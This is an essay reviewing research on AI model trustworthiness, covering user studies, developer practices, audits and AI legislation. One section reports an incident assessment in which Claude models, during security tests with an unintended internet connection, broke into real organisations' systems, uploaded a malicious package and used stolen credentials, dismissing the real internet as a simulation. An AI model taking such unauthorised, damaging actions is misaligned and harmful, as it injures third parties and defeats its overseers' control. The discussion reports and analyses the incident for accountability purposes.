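*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from FAccT and from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, reports that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. The reviewers screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that dealt with it in substance. Of these, 34 gave no explicit method of verification or validation. Verification means producing objective evidence that a system meets the chosen standards of trustworthiness, and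 validation means confirming this under real conditions of use. Five of the other nine relied on surveys.

About a third of the 43 papers are normative. They argue about what ought to be the case, so it would be odd to fault them for lacking a validation method. But even if all of them are among the 34 papers without one, that still leaves about 20 empirical papers that measured or modelled trustworthiness without checking the result.

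Mehrotra and colleagues also classified the 2024 paper, placing its concept of trustworthiness under "broader societal implications", its motive under trust and its application under personal assistance. They listed ethical charters and internal review bodies as its way of measuring trustworthiness. This is a strange choice, since a charter records what a developer has promised and does not measure how its assistant behaves. It also leaves out the user studies that Manzini and colleagues recommend. The reviewers name eight of the nine papers that offered verification or validation, and the 2024 paper is not among them. This is unsurprising for a paper without experiments, but it means other researchers have to turn its four conditions into measurements.

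### What recent user studies found

Manzini and colleagues predict that realistic human-like features will make an assistant seem friendly and familiar, and so lead users to trust, without good reason, that it shares their values and interests.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first part. In the study, 115 people, with an average age of 21, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and rated them on seven-point scales. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and of competence. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6. The change in warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, but competence had no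 reliable effect on those ratings.

The other 57 participants used chatbots with different levels of empathy. They found a chatbot more human when it seemed to share their feelings, but they did not trust it more. Their trust was about half a point higher when a chatbot seemed to understand their point of view. Seeming human is therefore less closely connected to being trusted than predicted.

The effect of warmth still matters for cases like the AI tutor. Kadambi and colleagues found that the warmest chatbots scored 0.4 points higher for competence than the coldest. If their answers were no better, friendliness had created the kind of false belief that the tutor is supposed to avoid. But the researchers did not report the answers' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. They also measured trust with a single question, which cannot separate trust in competence from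 trust in alignment.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is strong because it makes that separation. In the study, 270 Reddit users in the United States saw an assistant in a panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The panel randomly displayed either one function (a summary) or three (topic tags, a summary and a fact-check), with or without a short explanation of the assistant's output. Participants then rated the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, the three components of the 1995 model that the 2024 paper draws on.

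People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more. But after Mao and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made, neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably raised any of the three kinds of trust. Developers may therefore not gain users' trust by listing features.

The more relevant result is that people who found the assistant more like a person also tended to think it had their best interests in mind, even after the researchers controlled for how intelligent people thought it was. The standardised coefficient was 0.34 for benevolence, but close to zero for ability and integrity. Benevolence is one half of what the 2024 paper means by alignment, so this result fits the second part of the prediction fairly well.

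However, the evidence is only a correlation, because Mao and colleagues did not vary how human-like the assistant was and measured all these impressions in the same survey. People who already felt that the assistant was on their side may have then seen it as more human-like. Most participants did not find it very human, and the average rating was 2.6 out of 7.

### Agreement, delegation and checking

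A developer might try to measure alignment by how often the assistant makes the choice that a user's values favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give grounds for doubting that this is enough. They gave a questionnaire about values to 121 people in the United States and Britain, and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers commented on each dilemma:

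- one recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and argued from those values;
- one recommended the same option for reasons that appealed to a competing value;
- one argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

In 40% of cases, participants chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but disagreed with the decision they were expected to make. They chose the adviser that matched on both in 31% of cases and the one that matched only on the decision in 29%. Scoring the advisers only on agreement with the expected decision would have put the most popular one last. Some participants may have wanted a challenge from someone who cared about the same things, but the study did not establish their reasons. The questionnaire is also an imperfect guide to what each person would have decided.

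The preference faded when Park and colleagues asked about new tasks and let participants refuse all three advisers. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six situations, so the difference between 12% and 38% probably reflects reluctance to give up control. This reluctance slightly eases the worry that users trust assistants too much. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may be less cautious when an assistant can save them an hour of work.

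Professional programmers were less cautious about security while working with an AI assistant than they were in interviews. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 programmers about security, then watched 14 carry out programming tasks with Google's Gemini. The paper applies the 2024 account to coding assistants and argues that developers trust these tools despite having little evidence that the tools are competent or aligned on security. In the interviews, most participants rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many described security risks in detail.

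None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the assistant. (One passage in the paper puts the number at 12, but the abstract and several other passages say nobody did.) Only two caught security flaws the task description had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a type of attack he had not considered. Years of experience did not predict who would do well.

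The interview came first, which should, if anything, have made participants more alert. If trust is reliance with little monitoring, as Ferrario and Loi define it, several of these programmers trusted the assistant more than their moderate ratings suggested. A developer that relied on surveys would have missed this. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is, and without a comparison group that worked unaided, Bappy and colleagues cannot show that the assistant caused it.

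These studies do not yet confirm the full prediction about human-like features. Warmth increased trust a little, and people who saw an assistant as person-like also tended to see it as benevolent, but neither study compared that trust with how much the assistant deserved. The programmers relied on code they should have checked, but their misplaced trust was in the assistant's competence, and that study did not vary the assistant's manner. The study of advisers did not vary human-likeness either.

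Researchers could test all three parts at once with the hotel assistant. They would randomly give travellers a warm or a plain version, and make half of each favour hotels that pay. They would ask the travellers whether the assistant had their interests in mind, and record how often they accepted a hotel that suited them worse than another on offer. The prediction would hold if travellers with the warm, biased version were more likely to believe it had their interests in mind and accepted more of its bad recommendations.

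## What to ask of the developer and of outside bodies

Even if a developer tests its assistant and its users thoroughly and publishes honest results, users still have reason to ask about the company itself. Manzini and colleagues say this is because assistants are complex, work in complicated surroundings, and collect sensitive information.

AI models are complex, which limits what testers can find. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew larger, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. People discovered some surprising behaviour only after trying unusual requests or fine-tuning a model for a new purpose.

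An assistant also has to deal with other people's assistants. Suppose two friends each ask their assistant to arrange a dinner together. One assistant pays a deposit at its user's favourite restaurant before the other has replied, so the other must accept that restaurant or give up the dinner. Both have followed their instructions, so testing either one alone might not reveal a problem. Assistants can also leave everyone worse off, for example if thousands of them flood a ticket website because each gains its user a small advantage that way.

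Finally, an assistant that manages someone's affairs receives information about her health, money and friends. The assistant's design doesn't determine which employees can read that information or what the company does with it.

### Six questions for a developer

Manzini and colleagues recall two cases in which companies betrayed their customers: tobacco firms that misled smokers about the health risks, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The Volkswagen case is a useful warning for AI because the cars' software detected official tests and cut emissions only during them, so buyers could not tell from good test results whether the company was willing to cheat.

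The paper lists six practices through which developers can show they deserve trust. A user, or a journalist on her behalf, could ask the developer about each one.

| Practice | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Published principles | Which promise could an outsider catch the company breaking? |
| Internal review | Has the review body ever stopped or changed a product? |
| Risk framework | Which test result would prevent a release? |
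| Independent internal testing | Do the testers answer to someone other than the team that built the assistant? |
| Secure infrastructure | Who can read a user's passport details, and does a log record each time they do? |
| Monitoring after release | How soon does the company tell users about a serious failure? |

Published principles are the weakest evidence because they are so easy to publish. In a footnote, Manzini, Keeling and co-authors cite the observation that companies gain reputation as soon as they sign up to commitments and seldom suffer much for breaking them. A framework is stronger evidence if it names a result that would prevent a release, because following it could cost the company money. The authors also want developers to fund this work adequately and to involve the communities that an assistant will affect. A company could document the funding with a budget and the involvement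 with a list of changes it made in response.

### Claims that outsiders can prove false

Manzini and colleagues take the idea of "verifiable claims" from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). These are statements precise enough to be proved false, and evidence and arguments can show how likely they are to be true. One sample claim in that report is a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken this promise, because the company can interpret those interests itself. Another is a promise to follow the company's data usage protocols. An employee would break this promise by copying users' messages into a database that the protocols did not allow, and a log could show that this had happened.

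The developer of a travel assistant could likewise say "we put travellers first" or "no payment from a hotel changes what the assistant recommends". For claims like the second, Brundage and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering in which an explicit argument links the evidence to the claim. Here the evidence might be the results of the paired hotel test and the company's contracts with hotels, and the argument would explain why any effect of payment should have shown up in that evidence.

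However, a developer can choose which claims to make, so users should notice what a precise claim leaves out. For example, the claim about payments could be true of an assistant that favours hotels its developer owns. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values and the recourse it offers people.

### Why the developer's own evidence is not enough

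A developer that answers all six questions well is still reporting on itself. Manzini and colleagues point out that companies have commercial goals, states have national interests, and independent developers may want to build a reputation. Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a safety test could help someone misuse the model, but secrecy can also hide a poor test. The field has few settled standards, so an honest company may not know whether its review process works. No single company can deal with the combined effect of many companies' assistants on employment.

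Voluntary practices can also weaken over time. A third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Manzini and colleagues ask regulators, standards bodies, auditors, professional bodies and civil society groups to act as "custodians of public trust". These bodies would check that developers' monitoring is sound, hold developers to account and give users a way to seek redress. They can also ease the conflict between developers' secrecy and outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues explain that an auditor can inspect confidential material and report whether a developer's claims are accurate without publishing the material.

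Brundage and colleagues leave open whether the developer, the industry or the taxpayer should pay the auditor. They note that reputation helps keep financial auditors honest, because firms prefer credible ones. This may work less well for AI, where a few large developers would be the main clients and an auditor that offended one of them could lose much of its income.

### Anthropic's report on its own models

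In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

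The report corrects Anthropic's earlier explanation. In July the company disclosed three of the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

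The incidents are evidence against condition a.2, the assistant's alignment, provided that alignment includes respect for people other than the user. They have little bearing on a.1, since the models were capable of breaking in. For b.2, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, which is a reason to doubt its competence to build aligned systems. But the company published a correction that made its models look worse and released the transcript of the worst case, which is some evidence of its commitments. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the incidents are only limited evidence about whether someone can trust Claude to plan a holiday.

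The episode also supports the authors' case for outside scrutiny. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search and found it while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident from its own testing.

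### When one company makes the model and another deploys it

Responsibility for an assistant is often divided between companies, as it was when Anthropic's models failed in a test environment that another company had built. An airline, for example, might build a booking assistant on a licensed model. If the assistant books the wrong flights, the airline may be unable to inspect the model, and the model's maker may not have anticipated this use. Manzini and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands" and leave it unsolved.

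Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A fault in one of those model families could therefore affect many products whose users have never dealt with the company that made the model.

Lange assigns duties to whoever has the relevant control. A company that trains the model is responsible for the objectives it sets, one that monitors and updates the assistant is responsible for that work, and companies that share control share the duties. This is fair in principle, but a user cannot see who controls what, and each company could blame the other. A better arrangement would be for the airline to compensate the user and then settle the matter with the model's maker, as a shop does with the manufacturer of a faulty kettle. For this to work, the maker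 would have to tell the airline about known faults and remain liable for those that only the maker could have found.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

The evidence that developers now publish falls well short of what the paper asks for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scores AI model developers on 100 indicators. Its 13 companies averaged 41 points, 17 fewer than the year before. The average fell partly because the researchers had tightened several indicators and added four companies that scored badly. The other nine averaged about 50. But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

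IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, where the 2024 paper originated, was one of six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were more open than those that serve consumers, who are least able to investigate. A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its assistant is competent or aligned.

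Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

Staufer and colleagues found even less about the safety of agents. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no tests of their own, so a missing entry may mean that a company tested its agent but kept the results private, which still leaves users without the evidence.

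Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of their training data and give information to companies that build on their models. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties.

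The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July bill that would have required independent audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

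*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals that would all let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would settle part of the problem of many hands.

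These laws and bills concentrate on severe, large-scale risks, so a traveller would learn little from them about whether hotels pay for recommendations. Much of the information also goes only to officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope.) For example, a regulator may need the details of a safety test, while a traveller needs to be told plainly whether hotels pay to be recommended.

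### Does evidence justify trust or replace it?

Manzini and colleagues say that evidence supports justified trust, and also that it reduces the need for trust. Both can be true, because only some evidence concerns the developer's motives. If a regulator inspects hotel recommendations and fines companies for taking secret payments, a traveller can expect honest recommendations without knowing anything about those motives. Her expectation is then confidence rather than trust. If she learns that the developer turned down such payments before any law forbade them, she has evidence about its motives and so a reason to trust it.

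Legal requirements can even make motives harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are committed to their users' interests, and that 80% of the committed ones publish their safety tests voluntarily, compared with 20% of the rest. If a developer publishes, the probability that it is committed rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the law then requires every developer to publish its results, publication by itself is no longer evidence of commitment, and the probability stays at 0.5. Users still gain confidence, because the results may be informative and the law protects users from developers that would have kept their results secret.

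For most purposes this is a good exchange, since users need protection more than they need to know a company's character. But rules and audits cover only the conduct someone thought to regulate. When a developer decides how its assistant will use a new kind of personal data, users may again depend on the developer's motives. They also have to trust the auditors or have confidence in the auditors' supervisors. The paper's measures therefore replace much of the trust users would otherwise need to place in developers, and justify part of the trust that remains.

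Brundage and colleagues would not see this as a loss, because they define trust as evidence-based confidence in another party's claims. They call a developer trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for what it says.

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) hold that a trustworthy AI system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provide evidence of both. If a developer built an excellent assistant but revealed nothing about how it works, the assistant could still meet the conditions for trustworthiness set by Manzini, Keeling and co-authors. The lack of evidence would affect only whether users have good reason to trust it. Purves and colleagues would not consider the assistant trustworthy.

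The standard that Purves and colleagues set makes sense for the systems they have in mind, which help decide whether someone should receive a benefit or a penalty. Someone denied a disability payment can reasonably demand public evidence that the system behind the decision is sound. Purves and colleagues do not extend their account to AI in general, and it would suit a travel assistant less well. Travellers need to distinguish a bad assistant from a good but undocumented one, because they should avoid the first and ask for more information about the second.

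### Duties that hold even when nobody is harmed

Lange starts from the developer's power over its users, which he compares to that of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who exercises judgement over another person's important interests. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users cannot check most of the developer's decisions and come to rely on the assistant as they use it. In his view, the relationship is fiduciary because the developer has designed the assistant to present itself as acting for the user. A relationship with a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and personalised would qualify, though using an assistant for a single booking probably would not.

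He derives four duties from this relationship:

- loyalty, which forbids the developer to put its own interests or a third party's above the user's;
- care, which requires competent judgement and an effort to find out about harms that no single user could notice;
- good faith, which limits the purposes for which the developer may change the assistant;
- candour, which requires it to tell users important facts, including later changes.

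A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business from which she profits does wrong even if the investment succeeds. Loyalty also explains why a traveller can object when an assistant chooses between equally suitable hotels based on which one paid. The 2024 paper's condition a.2 explains the traveller's complaint less well, because the recommendation may have served her interests.

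Good faith can also restrain a well-meaning developer. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is better for them. It announces the change in advance and expects to lose engagement, so it is candid and has no selfish motive. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users did not authorise the developer to impose its own view of what is good for them. His view seems too strict when the change is mild and users can switch it off, and he recommends offering such options where possible.

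Loyalty is harder to define. Lange writes that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm, but also that developers may consider their commercial interests. Taken literally, the first claim would mean that almost every company that profits when customers stay is disloyal. The more workable reading is that a developer breaches loyalty when it lets the conflict shape its decisions about users. Lange says that a developer must remove a conflict if possible, otherwise keep the conflict from influencing its judgement, and stop the activity if it can do neither.

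His duty of care also has a drawback, which he acknowledges. To detect harms that build up slowly across many users, a company has to observe those users more closely and so hold more sensitive information about them. He therefore wants outsiders with no commercial tie to the company to review its monitoring, with access to its data and permission to publish what they find. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors would have a commercial tie, since they would be working for the companies they audit.
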